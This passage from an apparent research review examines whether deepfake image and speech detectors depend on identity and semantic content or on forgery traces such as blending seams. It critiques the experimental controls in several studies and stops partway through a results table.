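The main claim that face forgery detectors learn content by accident comes from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Robust Deepfake Detector*. They reasoned that a swapped face retains features of both people but matches neither exactly. The fakes in a training set therefore show somewhat different identities from the real videos, and a detector can lower its loss by learning which identities go with which label. Those associations are useless or misleading on a new dataset. They called this implicit identity leakage.

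They trained linear probes to identify people from the features of five detectors built on the ResNet, Xception and EfficientNet families. They reported the probes' accuracies only as curves, without exact numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They also plotted an EfficientNet detector's final features for 100 images of 10 people in two dimensions. Images of different people formed visibly separate groups.

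Dong and colleagues do not describe probing an untrained network, training a probe on shuffled labels, or probing the networks before detector training. All five networks had already learned to classify photographs of objects, so some of the identity information could come from that earlier training. Also, a person typically appears in only one FaceForensics++ video, so a probe can identify the person from that video's lighting, camera or compression rather than the face.

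The closest thing to a control is a comparison between an ordinary detector and the one the researchers designed to avoid the problem. Both started from the same pretrained ResNet-34, and identity was easier to read from the ordinary detector, so the way a detector is trained affects how much identity information it encodes. The comparison does not show whether ordinary training added identity information or the new method removed what was already there.

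To relate identity to performance, Dong and colleagues treated identity as what a detector gains from combining facial regions, beyond what each region contributes alone. They calculated this interaction with a method based on Shapley values, which divide a result among the parts that produced it, and used the AUROC of the interaction score to compare performance within a dataset and across datasets. They concluded that identity information harms detectors on unseen datasets. This measure of identity is rather indirect, because expression, pose and a seam around the whole face also involve several regions at once.

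The remedy has two parts. The first generates new training images from a fake frame and the real frame it was made from. Software finds the window where the two differ most and pastes only that part of the fake into the real frame. The result shows nearly the same person as the real frame, so identity no longer predicts the label. The second part, the Artifact Detection Module, adds layers that must locate the altered window, on the theory that a small area of a face rarely reveals whose it is. The table gives AUROC on whole videos for a ResNet-34 detector trained on FaceForensics++.

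| Training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real/fake labels only | 99.88% | 64.05% | 48.73% |
| With cropping, blur, noise and compression | 99.74% | 80.07% | 62.46% |
| With the new training images as well | 99.75% | 86.68% | 67.94% |
| With the Artifact Detection Module as well | 99.70% | 91.15% | 71.49% |

These are large gains on the two unseen datasets, with almost no loss on the familiar one. But the largest single gain comes from ordinary cropping, blur, noise and compression. Dong and colleagues suggest that these operations may disrupt identity to some degree. The operations surely disrupt fine traces more, since people remain recognisable in a mildly compressed photograph.

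Their results for Xception detectors trained on one forging program at a time are harder to reconcile with the identity explanation. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace one person's face with another's, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change expressions and leave the person nominally the same. If leaked identity were the main problem, the remedy should help most after training on the face swaps, but it helped most after training on the expression changes. Average AUROC over all four programs rose from 76.3% to 77.8% after training on DeepFakes and from 74.9% to 79.3% after FaceSwap, compared with 79.6% to 90.4% after Face2Face and 83.4% to 96.0% after NeuralTextures.

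The remedy also helped a detector trained on self-blended images, which are real faces blended with slightly altered copies of themselves. Its AUROC on DFDC-V2 rose from 72.4% to 79.6%. This is puzzling because the real and fake versions show the same person, so identity cannot predict the label. Much of the benefit most likely comes from showing the detector where the alteration is, which helps it learn better traces regardless of how the remedy affects its use of identity.

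The study gives reasonable evidence that ordinary face detectors encode identity, or at least something correlated with it, but only suggestive evidence that they use it.

### Later evidence from faces and voices

Later work has often treated the claim as settled. *FairForensics* (2026), for example, assumes that identity-related regions may dominate what a detector learns, so it perturbs those regions during training.

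In *SELFI*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) froze a face-recognition network that had not been trained on fakes, then trained a small classifier to tell real from fake using only the network's identity vectors. Within FaceForensics++, the results depended on the forging program. For the two face-swapping programs, the classifier transferred fairly well, with AUROC falling from 84.6% to 74.5% in their example. A classifier trained on Face2Face scored 82.6% on that program but 52.3% on DeepFakes, and one trained on NeuralTextures scored only 60.8% even on its own program. Kim and colleagues concluded that a detector should use identity selectively, and designed one that estimates how much weight to give identity in each image.

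This supports the claim that identity vectors contain information a detector could use, but it does not show that ordinary detectors use it. The Face2Face result also suggests that the vectors contain more than identity. Face2Face nominally leaves the person's identity unchanged, so a classifier that scores 82.6% may well be relying on manipulation traces that the recognition network happened to preserve.

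Speech detectors raise the same issue, with the speaker's voice in place of the face. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, proposed a score for how strongly a verdict depends on the speaker. For a recording *A* with fake probability *p*, they compute

σ(log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + 5 cos(*A*, *S*))

for ten other speakers *S*, where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and cos(*A*, *S*) is the similarity between the two voices according to a separate speaker-recognition network. The score is the spread of the ten results, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. On one dataset, recordings that the detector AASIST got wrong had a median score 29 times higher than those it got right.

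However, the detector runs only once, on the original recording, and the speakers enter the formula afterwards. The spread depends heavily on how close *p* is to one half. For example, if the middle of the range of similarities runs from 0.1 to 0.3 (invented figures), the spread is about 0.20 when *p* is 50% and 0.03 when *p* is 1%, although the voices are equally similar in both cases. Dar and Ross found that their score predicted AASIST's errors with an AUROC of 95.4%, while closeness to one half alone reached 93.6%, so most of the effect seems to come from ordinary uncertainty.

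In their other experiment, Dar and Ross altered the recordings themselves, using voice-conversion software to give genuine speech another speaker's voice while preserving the words. AASIST's output changed by an average of 0.107 for the 250 recordings with the highest scores and 0.006 for the 250 with the lowest. But converted speech is synthetic, so the output of a detector that responded only to traces of synthesis should also change, and any disturbance will change the output more for recordings near the decision boundary. Converting each recording to its own speaker's voice would show how much of the change comes from the conversion itself. Dar and Ross describe their findings as consistent with reliance on speaker identity, not as proof of it.

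### Erasing what a probe finds

A probe can also supply the means to test use. Once a researcher knows which direction in representation space carries a property, she can remove that direction and see whether the verdict changes. This is amnesic probing, and the removal step is linear concept erasure. If *u* is a vector of length one that points along the direction, the edited representation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*.

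Every image now has a value of zero along *u*. A new probe may still find the property in some other direction. If it does, she removes that direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than chance. She then runs the rest of the detector, with its weights unchanged, on *h*′.

If the last layer scores an image by computing *w*·*h*, erasing a unit direction *u* from *h* changes the score by −(*u*·*h*)(*w*·*u*). The change is zero for every image when *w* and *u* are at right angles. A probe could then read the property from *h* even though the last layer doesn't use it.

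In *SNAP*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied erasure to WavLM, a speech encoder that represents speakers' voices in detail. They averaged the representations for each speaker, found the five directions along which these averages differ most, and removed them. They then trained a simple classifier to detect synthetic speech from what was left. On recordings collected outside the laboratory, its equal error rate (the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common) was 15.4%, compared with 22.2% for a classifier on WavLM without erasure.

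The improvement may not come from the erasure. Jung and colleagues took their features from WavLM's 8th and 22nd layers, while the comparison classifier used the last layer, so the two differed in more than speaker information. The evidence that voices dominated the representation before erasure is also mixed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the unedited features scored only 0.026 for clustering by speaker and 0.118 for clustering by real versus synthetic speech. After erasure, these scores became −0.002 and 0.181. Because the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited features, the experiment tests whether a detector needs speaker information, not whether an existing detector uses it. Testing the latter would require keeping the existing detector's weights unchanged.

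Erasing one feature can also alter others. In the earlier toy model, let the content feature *c* stand for glasses and the score equal the trace strength *t*, so that the detector does not use glasses. Suppose the fake faces in the dataset wear glasses more often than the real ones, so that the average difference between faces with and without glasses is 0.6 in *t* and 0.8 in *c*. A researcher who takes (0.6, 0.8) as the glasses direction and erases it will turn an image with *t* = 1 and *c* = 0 into one with *t* = 0.64 and *c* = −0.48. The score falls by 36%, and she may wrongly conclude that the detector was using glasses. Estimating the direction from data in which real and fake faces wear glasses equally often avoids this particular error. She should also erase the same number of random directions, to see how much erasure unrelated to glasses changes the verdict.

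The damage is likely to be worse where a representation uses few directions, as in the Xception detector that Vanian and colleagues studied. Removing five important directions there could erase much of what the detector had computed. The later layers would also receive activations unlike any in training, and their output might change for that reason alone. An unchanged verdict would also be inconclusive, because linear erasure can leave the property in a nonlinear form that later layers can still use.

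## Changing the image to see what the verdict depends on

Erasing a property inside a detector can disturb the network in ways that are hard to control. Researchers can change the image instead. If editing one property of the image changes the score, the detector was using either that property or something else the edit introduced. Most of the work in designing these experiments goes into ruling out the second explanation.

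### The logic of a controlled edit

Write *s*(*c*, *t*) for the score a detector gives to an image with content *c* and traces *t*. A researcher can change the traces to *t*′ and keep the content, or change the content to *c*′ and keep the traces, which gives two differences:

trace effect = *s*(*c*, *t*′) − *s*(*c*, *t*)

content effect = *s*(*c*′, *t*) − *s*(*c*, *t*)

The detector uses the traces if the trace effect is not zero, and the content if the content effect is not zero. One effect can't be inferred from the other. An experiment may show that a seam around a face greatly changes the verdict, but the detector may also respond to the face itself.

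The effect of traces is easier to measure than the effect of content, because a photograph with added noise still shows the same thing. Changing the content usually requires software that leaves traces of its own. Suppose a researcher uses an AI image editor to remove the glasses from a portrait, and the detector's fake score rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Before she concludes that the detector uses glasses, she should have the same editor redraw the face with the glasses still on. If that copy scores 0.40, the editor accounts for 0.30 of the rise and the glasses for only 0.05. Some edits change content and traces at once, such as removing an image's colour, which removes colour traces along with the colours of the objects.

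A difference in file format can ruin a comparison. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, trained a small network, ResNet-18, on faces from one GAN and tested it on faces from another, StyleGAN. They measured average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about 50% for guessing when real and fake images are equally common. The network scored 64.8% when real and fake images were processed identically, and 100% when they were saved in different formats, JPEG and PNG. It had apparently learned to recognise the format, even though the researchers had later resized all the images in the same way. An edited image and its unedited counterpart therefore need to go through the same saving steps.

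The non-semantic test by Bammey and colleagues, which merges two differently processed versions of the same photograph, has this kind of control built in. They first halved the size of each raw photograph, which erased most of the original camera's traces. If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the two processed versions, and the mask *M* is 1 inside the "forged" region and 0 outside, the forged image is

*F* = (1 − *M*)*P*₀ + *M P*₁.

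The researchers made separate datasets in which the two versions differ in only one way, such as the amount of noise or the position of the 8-by-8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses. A tool's scores across these datasets indicate which trace it depends on. The table gives average scores for masks unrelated to the picture, with 0 being chance and 1 being perfect.

| Tool | Noise level | Colour mosaic shifted | JPEG blocks shifted | JPEG quality |
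|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised demosaicing network | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ZERO, a JPEG method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Noiseprint, a general neural tool | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Noiseprint fails on both kinds of shift because it is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. A repeating pattern therefore produces the same responses wherever the pattern starts. The repetition breaks only at the border of the forged region, so the network has very little to detect.

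This method isolates trace effects very well. But the tools tested are designed to locate an altered region, whereas most deepfake detectors return a single score for the whole image. Finding out what those detectors rely on requires a similar experiment on faces.

### The Alpha Blending Hypothesis

A common way to blend a swapped face into the original frame is alpha blending, which computes

*I* = *M* ⊙ *F* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *B*.

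Here *F* is the altered face, *B* is the original frame, *M* is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the result shows the new face, and where it is 0, the result shows the original frame. Subtracting *B* from both sides gives

*I* − *B* = *M* ⊙ (*F* − *B*),

so the paste changes the frame by the difference between the two images, cut to the shape of the mask. If the face and the frame matched perfectly along the edge, there would be no seam. In practice they usually differ a little in colour, sharpness or noise.

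In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) propose that leading single-frame detectors work mainly by finding such seams, and that they depend much less on semantic errors or on traces from the generator itself. The detectors they tested include Effort, ForAda, FS-VFM and GenD, which several of the researchers had built. All had been trained on FaceForensics++, where the fakes are faces blended into real frames.

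Their first experiment used self-blended images, which contain a seam but no generated content. The researchers replaced all the fakes in nine test datasets with self-blended versions of the real faces. None of the detectors had been trained on such images. ForAda still reached a mean AUROC of 97.4%, and a version of GenD called GenD-PE reached 97.6%. FS-VFM was less sensitive but scored 90.6%.

These results show that a detector can give a high fake score to an image with no trace of a generator. A seam is enough, perhaps with help from the slight distortion that self-blending also introduces. The results don't establish Yermakov and colleagues' stronger claim that the features detectors learn from FaceForensics++ are "functionally identical" to these blending boundaries. A detector that responded to both seams and misshapen eyes would do just as well on this test, because the test contains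 no misshapen eyes.

The relabelling experiment tests how much performance depends on the seam. The researchers trained a detector, built on an image encoder called PE, with 720 real samples and 2,880 fakes from FaceForensics++. They then trained two more versions with 720 self-blended samples added, labelled "real" in one version and "fake" in the other. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 15 datasets and the individual results for three of them.

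| Training set | Mean | FaceForensics++ | DFDC | DeepSpeak v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 89.3% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| Self-blended images labelled real | 82.8% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 58.8% |
| Self-blended images labelled fake | 91.1% | 97.2% | 81.1% | 74.2% |

When self-blended images are labeled real in training, a seam no longer reliably predicts the "fake" label, so training should discourage the detector from using it. A detector that relied only on generator traces or semantic errors should have lost little, since self-blended images contain neither. The 6.5-point loss is therefore good evidence that the seam contributes to performance.

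But 82.8% is far above chance. The relabelled detector beats chance by 32.8 points, about five sixths of the ordinary detector's 39.3, and on FaceForensics++ itself it loses less than two points. It may have found other evidence, such as generator traces or content. It may also still use seams, having learned to distinguish those in self-blended images from those in actual forgeries. Testing it on other harmless seams, such as the ones in the brightness experiment described below, would help to tell whether it does. A more basic limit is that the relabelled detector is a different network, so it shows what a detector can do after training discourages the use of seams, but not how much the original detector relied on them.

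Results for other blending methods complicate the hypothesis further. Poisson blending preserves the local contrasts in a pasted region while adjusting its colours to fit the surroundings. GenD-PE scored 97.7% on self-blended images made this way, about the same as with alpha blending. Yet labelling these images "real" during training lowered the mean AUROC by only 1.1 points, to 88.2%. Doing the same with Laplacian blending, which blends coarse and fine detail separately, lowered the mean AUROC to 87.3%. A detector can therefore be extremely sensitive to a cue that it hardly needs for catching real forgeries. Perhaps the detector trained with the Poisson images labelled "real" learned to disregard Poisson seams but kept using alpha seams. If so, it was responding to something more specific than blending in general.

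The brightness experiment gives cleaner evidence and uses existing detectors without retraining them. Yermakov and colleagues took 178 real videos, cut out the face, brightened it by 0% to 100%, and pasted it back in the same place. They used either a hard-edged mask, which switches abruptly from 0 to 1, or a soft-edged mask, blurred with a Gaussian filter of width σ = 7. The real class included frames brightened all over by the same amount, so detectors could not separate the classes by overall brightness.

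A 10% increase raises a skin pixel from, say, 150 to 165. With a hard edge, the full 15-level jump occurs between neighbouring pixels. The blurred mask leaves the middle of the face just as bright but spreads most of the jump over about 18 pixels, if σ is measured in pixels.

With hard edges, GenD-PE's AUROC exceeded 96% at a brightness increase of 10%. Effort and ForAda scored about 80% and 78% at that level, and both reached about 98% at 20%. With soft edges, GenD-PE needed an increase of about 60% to match its hard-edge score, and Effort and ForAda needed between 40% and 60% to pass 85%. FS-VFM's AUROC levelled off at about 75% with either kind of edge.

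Because the hard and soft versions show the same unnaturally bright face, the difference in the detectors' responses must come from the edge. This shows directly that three of the detectors use a trace. The results with soft edges are harder to interpret. The detectors did eventually flag the soft-edged face, which may be a semantic inconsistency, since the light in the scene could not have made it so much brighter than its surroundings. They may have been comparing the face with the scene, or only responding to an unusual gradient. Brightening a face-sized patch of wall in the same way would help distinguish these explanations, and would show whether a hard seam matters more around a face than elsewhere.

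### Beyond pasted faces

If seams are enough, a detector should be able to learn from them alone. Yermakov and colleagues tested this by training BlenD on 25,000 real images and self-blended copies, with no generated faces. It averaged 91.3% on 15 datasets, compared with 90.4% for GenD-PE, which was trained on actual deepfakes. BlenD's training set also had much more varied real faces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seams.

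A fairer comparison keeps the real images the same and changes only the fakes. For DeepSpeak v2, replacing the original fakes with self-blended ones raised the mean AUROC on other datasets from 67.6% to 90.0%. For FaceForensics++, the mean changed little, from 88.8% to 87.6%. This fits the hypothesis, because the original FaceForensics++ fakes already contain many seams. The results also reflect the makeup of the benchmarks, which consist mostly of pasted faces, so a detector that looks for pasting scores well on them.

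FS-VFM is the main reason not to extend the hypothesis to every detector. On the same 15 datasets it averaged 90.0%, nearly the same as GenD-PE, although it was much less sensitive to the brightness edits. Averaging its outputs with BlenD's raised the score to 94.0%. The two detectors evidently make different mistakes, so a detector trained on seams misses useful evidence in these videos. The experiment doesn't show whether that evidence is semantic.

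The researchers also compared forging programs. In DeepSpeak v2, the six detectors they tested averaged 89.8% on Diff2Lip, which generates a face with a diffusion model and pastes it back, and 60.9% on LivePortrait, which does not explicitly paste anything back. Four other programs fell in between, and of these, the two that paste were easier to detect than the two that do not. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the programs differ in many other ways.

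On the wholly generated faces in a dataset called RedFace, the AUROC was 30.4% for ForAda, 29.7% for Effort and 23.9% for GenD-PE. Scores this far below 50% mean that the detectors usually rated a generated face as more genuine than a real one. A detector that relied only on seams would have scored about 50% if it found none in either class. Perhaps the real photographs contained more edges that resemble seams, or the generated faces had some property that the detectors associated with real ones. BlenD reached 71.5% on the same faces, even though every fake in its training set had a seam and these had none. It must have been responding to something else, possibly a difference in how the dataset's creators processed the real and fake images.

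The hypothesis concerns detectors trained on pasted faces, and it is well supported for several of them. These results do not show what a detector would use if it were trained on wholly generated images instead. Those images have no seams, so training would have to favour other evidence, such as the decoder trace that Nebioglu and colleagues identified.

### Detectors that see only small patches

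An older experiment addresses wholly generated faces by limiting what the detector can see. Chai and colleagues took the Xception network, which has 12 blocks of layers, and cut it off after an early block. If the cut comes after the second block, each output depends only on a square 43 pixels wide, in an image 299 pixels wide. The shortened network gives every patch its own fake probability, and the score for the image is the average:

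*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of patches and *p*ᵢ is the probability for patch *i*.

Such a detector cannot recognise mismatched earrings, because a patch showing the left ear adds the same amount to the score whatever hangs from the right ear. A hoop and a stud may score higher than two hoops, but on average the two mismatched pairs (hoop and stud, stud and hoop) must score exactly the same as the two matching pairs. The design therefore removes a class of semantic evidence without any image editing.

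The researchers trained their detectors on celebrity photographs and on faces generated by Progressive GAN, an early GAN trained on those photographs. They tested the detectors on images from other generators, and the table gives the average precision. The StyleGAN columns use a new collection of real faces. The last column gives results for a generator based on a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that does not use a GAN's convolutional layers.

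| Detector | Width of visible patch | StyleGAN | StyleGAN2 | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, cut after block 2 | 43 pixels | 90.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Xception, cut after block 4 | 187 pixels | 95.9% | 90.6% | 42.8% |
| Complete Xception | Whole face | 85.7% | 74.3% | 41.0% |

The detector with the smallest patches did better than the complete network on all three generators, with less than 1% as many parameters. It might have generalised better because a smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training data. To check this, Chai and colleagues added layers to the 43-pixel detector without widening its patches. Its scores on the StyleGAN faces fell only slightly, to 87.8% and 89.4%, so the small patches probably matter more than the small number of parameters. However, on faces from Glow, another type of generator, a complete network trained with blurred and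 compressed images outscored the best patch detector, 97.3% to 95.5%.

A detector therefore does not need the global arrangement of a face to recognise these fakes. When the complete networks failed, they may have been relying on global content specific to the training set, or on traces that extend over larger areas. In another test, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on one GAN and tested it on three others that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise training. Its average precision dropped from almost 100% to between 95% and 98.4%, while the patch detectors stayed at 100%. The complete network had apparently learned quirks of the generator it was trained on, which could have been in the content or the traces.

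Small patches still show some content. A patch one seventh as wide as the image can easily contain teeth or part of an eye. The most informative patches often showed hair or background, and badly drawn hair falls somewhere between a trace and content.

To reduce differences in content, the researchers also made GAN copies of the real photographs by searching for the output that most closely matched each one. A detector trained on 43-pixel patches, with only these copies as fakes, still scored 84.0% on StyleGAN and 84.3% on StyleGAN2. The copies are imperfect, so some differences in content remain, but training evidently did not require fakes that showed different people.

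### Inverted faces

Turning a picture upside down changes its appearance but not its pixel values, so most traces of forgery survive, although their orientation changes. People recognise inverted faces less accurately than upright ones, which psychologists usually attribute to specialised processing of a face as a whole. Testing both people and a detector on inverted faces could therefore show whether the detector relies on similar processing.

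*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison in two online experiments with 15,016 participants. In one, 5,524 people saw pairs of videos, a deepfake and its original, and chose which was fake. They were 5.6 percentage points less accurate when the videos were upside down. In the other, people judged single videos and were compared directly with the model that had won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which had 2,116 teams. On 50 ordinary videos, the model was right 80% of the time and recruited participants were right 66% of the time. Averaging the participants' answers for each video raised their accuracy to 76%.

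The researchers also disrupted the faces by inverting them, misaligning their parts or covering parts of them. They report that these changes made people less accurate but mostly did not affect the model. They interpret this as evidence that specialised processing of faces helps people detect deepfakes.

The difference suggests that the model does not depend on the normal arrangement of an upright face the way people do, which is what one would expect from a detector of traces. But the model may still have used content, because a network can learn to recognise a mouth in any orientation. Researchers could test this by training a probe to read facial expression from the model's representations of upright faces and then trying the probe on inverted ones. If the probe still worked, the model's steady performance would be weak evidence against its use of content. The model's training may also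 have prepared it for these changes. The winning team trained it on images altered in many ways, including by blanking out a grid of squares, so its training included partly hidden faces.

The 5.6-point loss from inversion is also too small to show that people detect deepfakes by viewing the face as a whole and not by attending to fine artifacts, though *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites the human results as a sign of this. For half of the pairs in that experiment, more than 83% of participants chose correctly, so much of their ability probably survived inversion. They may also have used blurred edges or flickering skin.

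A few extra videos showed political leaders. The model gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% probability of being fake and one of Vladimir Putin 8%, and most participants did better than the model on these videos. People may have used what they knew about the two men, which a model trained on videos of unknown actors could not do. *Is this real?*, a later comparison of people and machines, notes that familiarity may have affected performance. With only two such deepfakes, the result is little more than an illustration.

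Agreement between people and a detector would not show that they use the same evidence either. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) compared people with a model that classifies videos by how faces move. People and the model tended to give the same answers for emotional videos, but people's accuracy did not vary with the two features most diagnostic for the model. Of the 34 features that helped predict people's answers, only four were among the eight that helped detect deepfakes. People's overall accuracy was 50.5%, so they were not successfully using any of the features.

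### Words and sounds in fake speech

For speech, the natural distinction is between the words and the acoustic traces that synthesis leaves. A controlled test would change the traces while keeping the words, then change the words while keeping the same voice, synthesiser and recording conditions.

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first half of this test in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* They studied three detectors, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, all built on the WavLM speech encoder. They used an attribution method to find the moments in 100 recordings that contributed most to each score, and had three researchers label what was happening at those moments. They concluded that AASIST relies mainly on pauses and background sound, CA-MHFA on flaws in individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

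They then checked these descriptions by altering the suspected cues throughout a large test set. The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better.

| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Pauses made to resemble genuine silence | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loud speech sounds smoothed over | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| Frequencies from 1,000 to 1,600 Hz weakened | 4.53% | 5.55% | 4.53% |
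| Loud and quiet passages made more even | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

Changing the pauses greatly affected AASIST's scores but hardly affected its ability to distinguish fakes from real recordings. At its original threshold, AASIST went from accepting 4.06% of the fakes as genuine to accepting 99.99%. Staněk and colleagues call this a direct validation of their description of AASIST as relying on silence. But the equal error rate, which allows the threshold to move, rose by only about one percentage point, because the edit shifted nearly all the scores towards "genuine" and left the fakes almost as well separated from the real recordings as before.

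The results for loud speech sounds fit the descriptions even less well. Smoothing them did not affect CA-MHFA, which supposedly specializes in speech sounds, but it more than quadrupled AASIST's error rate. The smoothing may have removed evidence AASIST had been using. This is more likely than the researchers' suggestion that AASIST treats the smoothing itself as a sign of forgery, which should mostly have made it flag more genuine recordings as fake. The share of genuine recordings it flagged did rise, from 4.06% to 8.73%, but the share of fakes it accepted as genuine rose much further, to 22.41%. Smoothing an equal number of randomly chosen moments would show how much of the effect was specific to the loud sounds.

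Smoothing over speech sounds removes parts of words along with any traces they contain, so it cannot separate the two. Evening out the volume does keep the words the same, and it made all three detectors flag more genuine speech, with CA-MHFA's rate rising from 5.26% to 11.93%. The researchers think the effect resembles that of heavy audio compression, which the detectors also tend to mistake for synthesis. This is a clear trace effect, but the experiment did not include a test that changed only the words.

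*What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) uses recordings in which the speech and the background sound can each be real or fake independently. This design can show which part of a recording the detector relies on, but not whether the words matter. To test that, the same people and the same synthesiser could each produce two sets of sentences, such as one about the weather and one asking for a bank transfer. If the requests for money got higher fake scores in both genuine and synthetic recordings, the detector would probably be using either the words or the sounds that make them up. Telling which would require sentences that sound nearly the same but differ in meaning.

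## Detectors built on encoders pretrained to represent meaning

Many current detectors start from CLIP or a similar encoder that has already learned to represent what pictures show. Finding semantic content in such a detector is unsurprising, because the encoder represented it before any training on forgeries. The important questions are whether the detector still represents that content after this training and whether its classifications depend on it.

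### From a frozen encoder to a fine-tuned one

The simplest design leaves the encoder as it is. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, passed each image through CLIP with all its weights frozen and trained a single linear layer on the 768 numbers that came out. If φ(*x*) is CLIP's vector for an image *x*, the fake probability is

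*p* = σ(*w*·φ(*x*) + *b*),

and training with the usual cross-entropy loss adjusts only *w* and *b*. The detector is therefore a linear probe that predicts "fake" where an earlier example predicted "glasses". The researchers also tried a version with no training at all, which gives an image the label of the most similar image in a stored collection of real and fake ones.

Ojha and colleagues were responding to the failure of an existing detector trained on real photographs and fakes made by Progressive GAN (ProGAN). In a test on a latent diffusion model, it correctly classified 99.6% of real photographs but only 3.1% of generated images. They concluded that the network had learned to detect GAN-like traces and classified everything else as real, which made "real" a "sink class". They reasoned that an encoder never trained to separate real from fake would not have this bias. On diffusion and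 other generators absent from training, their linear version was more accurate than the older detector by 23.4 percentage points, and the version without training by 25.9.

The detector's ability to generalise may not come from meaning alone. Ojha and colleagues expected real and fake images to differ mainly in low-level detail, and chose a version of CLIP that divides the image into small patches partly because it might capture such detail. They also found that an encoder trained on ImageNet, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, did not work. That encoder also represents objects, so representing what a picture shows is evidently not enough.

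Later detectors also change the encoder, a step called fine-tuning. FatFormer, C2P-CLIP and Forensics Adapter add small trainable modules or adjust the text prompts that accompany the images, while GenD retrains a tiny fraction of CLIP's weights. Effort uses singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much variation they account for. Effort then freezes the dominant directions from pretraining and trains only the rest, assuming that the dominant ones hold useful semantic knowledge.

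### Identity after fine-tuning

Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, argue that this inherited knowledge harms detection. They propose that when traces are faint or unfamiliar, a fine-tuned detector falls back on the content its encoder already represented, such as a person's identity or an object's category. They call this semantic fallback.

To look for it, they fine-tuned CLIP on FaceForensics++ and measured how strongly its representations still grouped images by person. Their measure, the identity similarity gap, is

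Δ*S* = E[cos(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) | same person] − E[cos(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) | different people],

where *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are the representations of two images, and their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If images of the same person had an average similarity of 0.8 and images of different people 0.5, the gap would be 0.3. The table gives the gaps at CLIP's final layer.

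| Test dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.385 | 0.398 |
| DFDC | 0.392 | 0.413 |

Fine-tuning leaves the identity structure almost unchanged. The table also includes results from before detector training, which Dong and colleagues' study of identity leakage did not have. Nearly all the identity structure here came from pretraining, so we need not suppose that the detector learned about identity in order to catch fakes.

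The gap shrank on the familiar dataset and grew on the two unfamiliar ones. Shuai and colleagues go further and take this as a sign that fallback is worse on unfamiliar data. But these final-layer changes are only 0.013 to 0.021. In earlier layers, fine-tuning changed the gap by up to 0.011 in the same direction on all three datasets, so shifts nearly this large occur that are unrelated to familiarity. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would show whether the final-layer pattern is stable.

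The gap is also an imperfect measure of how much identity information a representation holds. Suppose two people are represented by unit vectors at right angles to each other. Images of the same person then have a similarity of 1 and images of different people 0, so the gap is 1. If we add the same third unit vector, at right angles to both, to every image's representation, the similarity between different people rises to 0.5 and the gap falls to 0.5, although the two people are as easy to tell apart as before. Fine-tuning could change the gap in this way without adding or removing information about identity.

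The survival of identity does not show that it affects the verdict. Shuai and colleagues therefore compared images that the detector classified correctly with those it got wrong. They averaged frozen CLIP's representations for each person in the FaceForensics++ training set and found the directions along which these averages differ most. If the columns of a matrix *U* hold those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, then *UU*ᵀ*f* is the part of a representation *f* that lies along them. The semantic subspace occupancy is the share of the representation's squared length that this part accounts for:

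*r* = ‖*UU*ᵀ*f*‖² ÷ ‖*f*‖².

Misclassified images had a higher average occupancy on all three datasets. This fits semantic fallback, but it would also happen in a detector that ignored identity. Suppose a fake's representation consists of an identity part with a squared length of 1 and a trace part, at right angles to it, with a squared length of 3. Its occupancy is 25%. If compression reduces the trace part's squared length to 1, the occupancy rises to 50%, and a detector that uses only the trace is more likely to miss the fake. The higher occupancy may therefore mean only that the misclassified images contained less evidence of forgery.

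### Subtracting identity from the features

Shuai and colleagues next tried to change the representation directly. They took frozen CLIP features and subtracted part of the identity component:

*f*^(λ) = *f* − λ*UU*ᵀ*f*.

This is the concept erasure used in amnesic probing, applied to several directions at once and with adjustable strength. At λ = 0 the features are unchanged, and at λ = 1 the identity component would be gone. For each strength, the researchers trained a new linear probe on FaceForensics++ to tell real from fake. The table lists the probes' scores.

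| Strength of subtraction (λ) | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged) | 84.8 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.2 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

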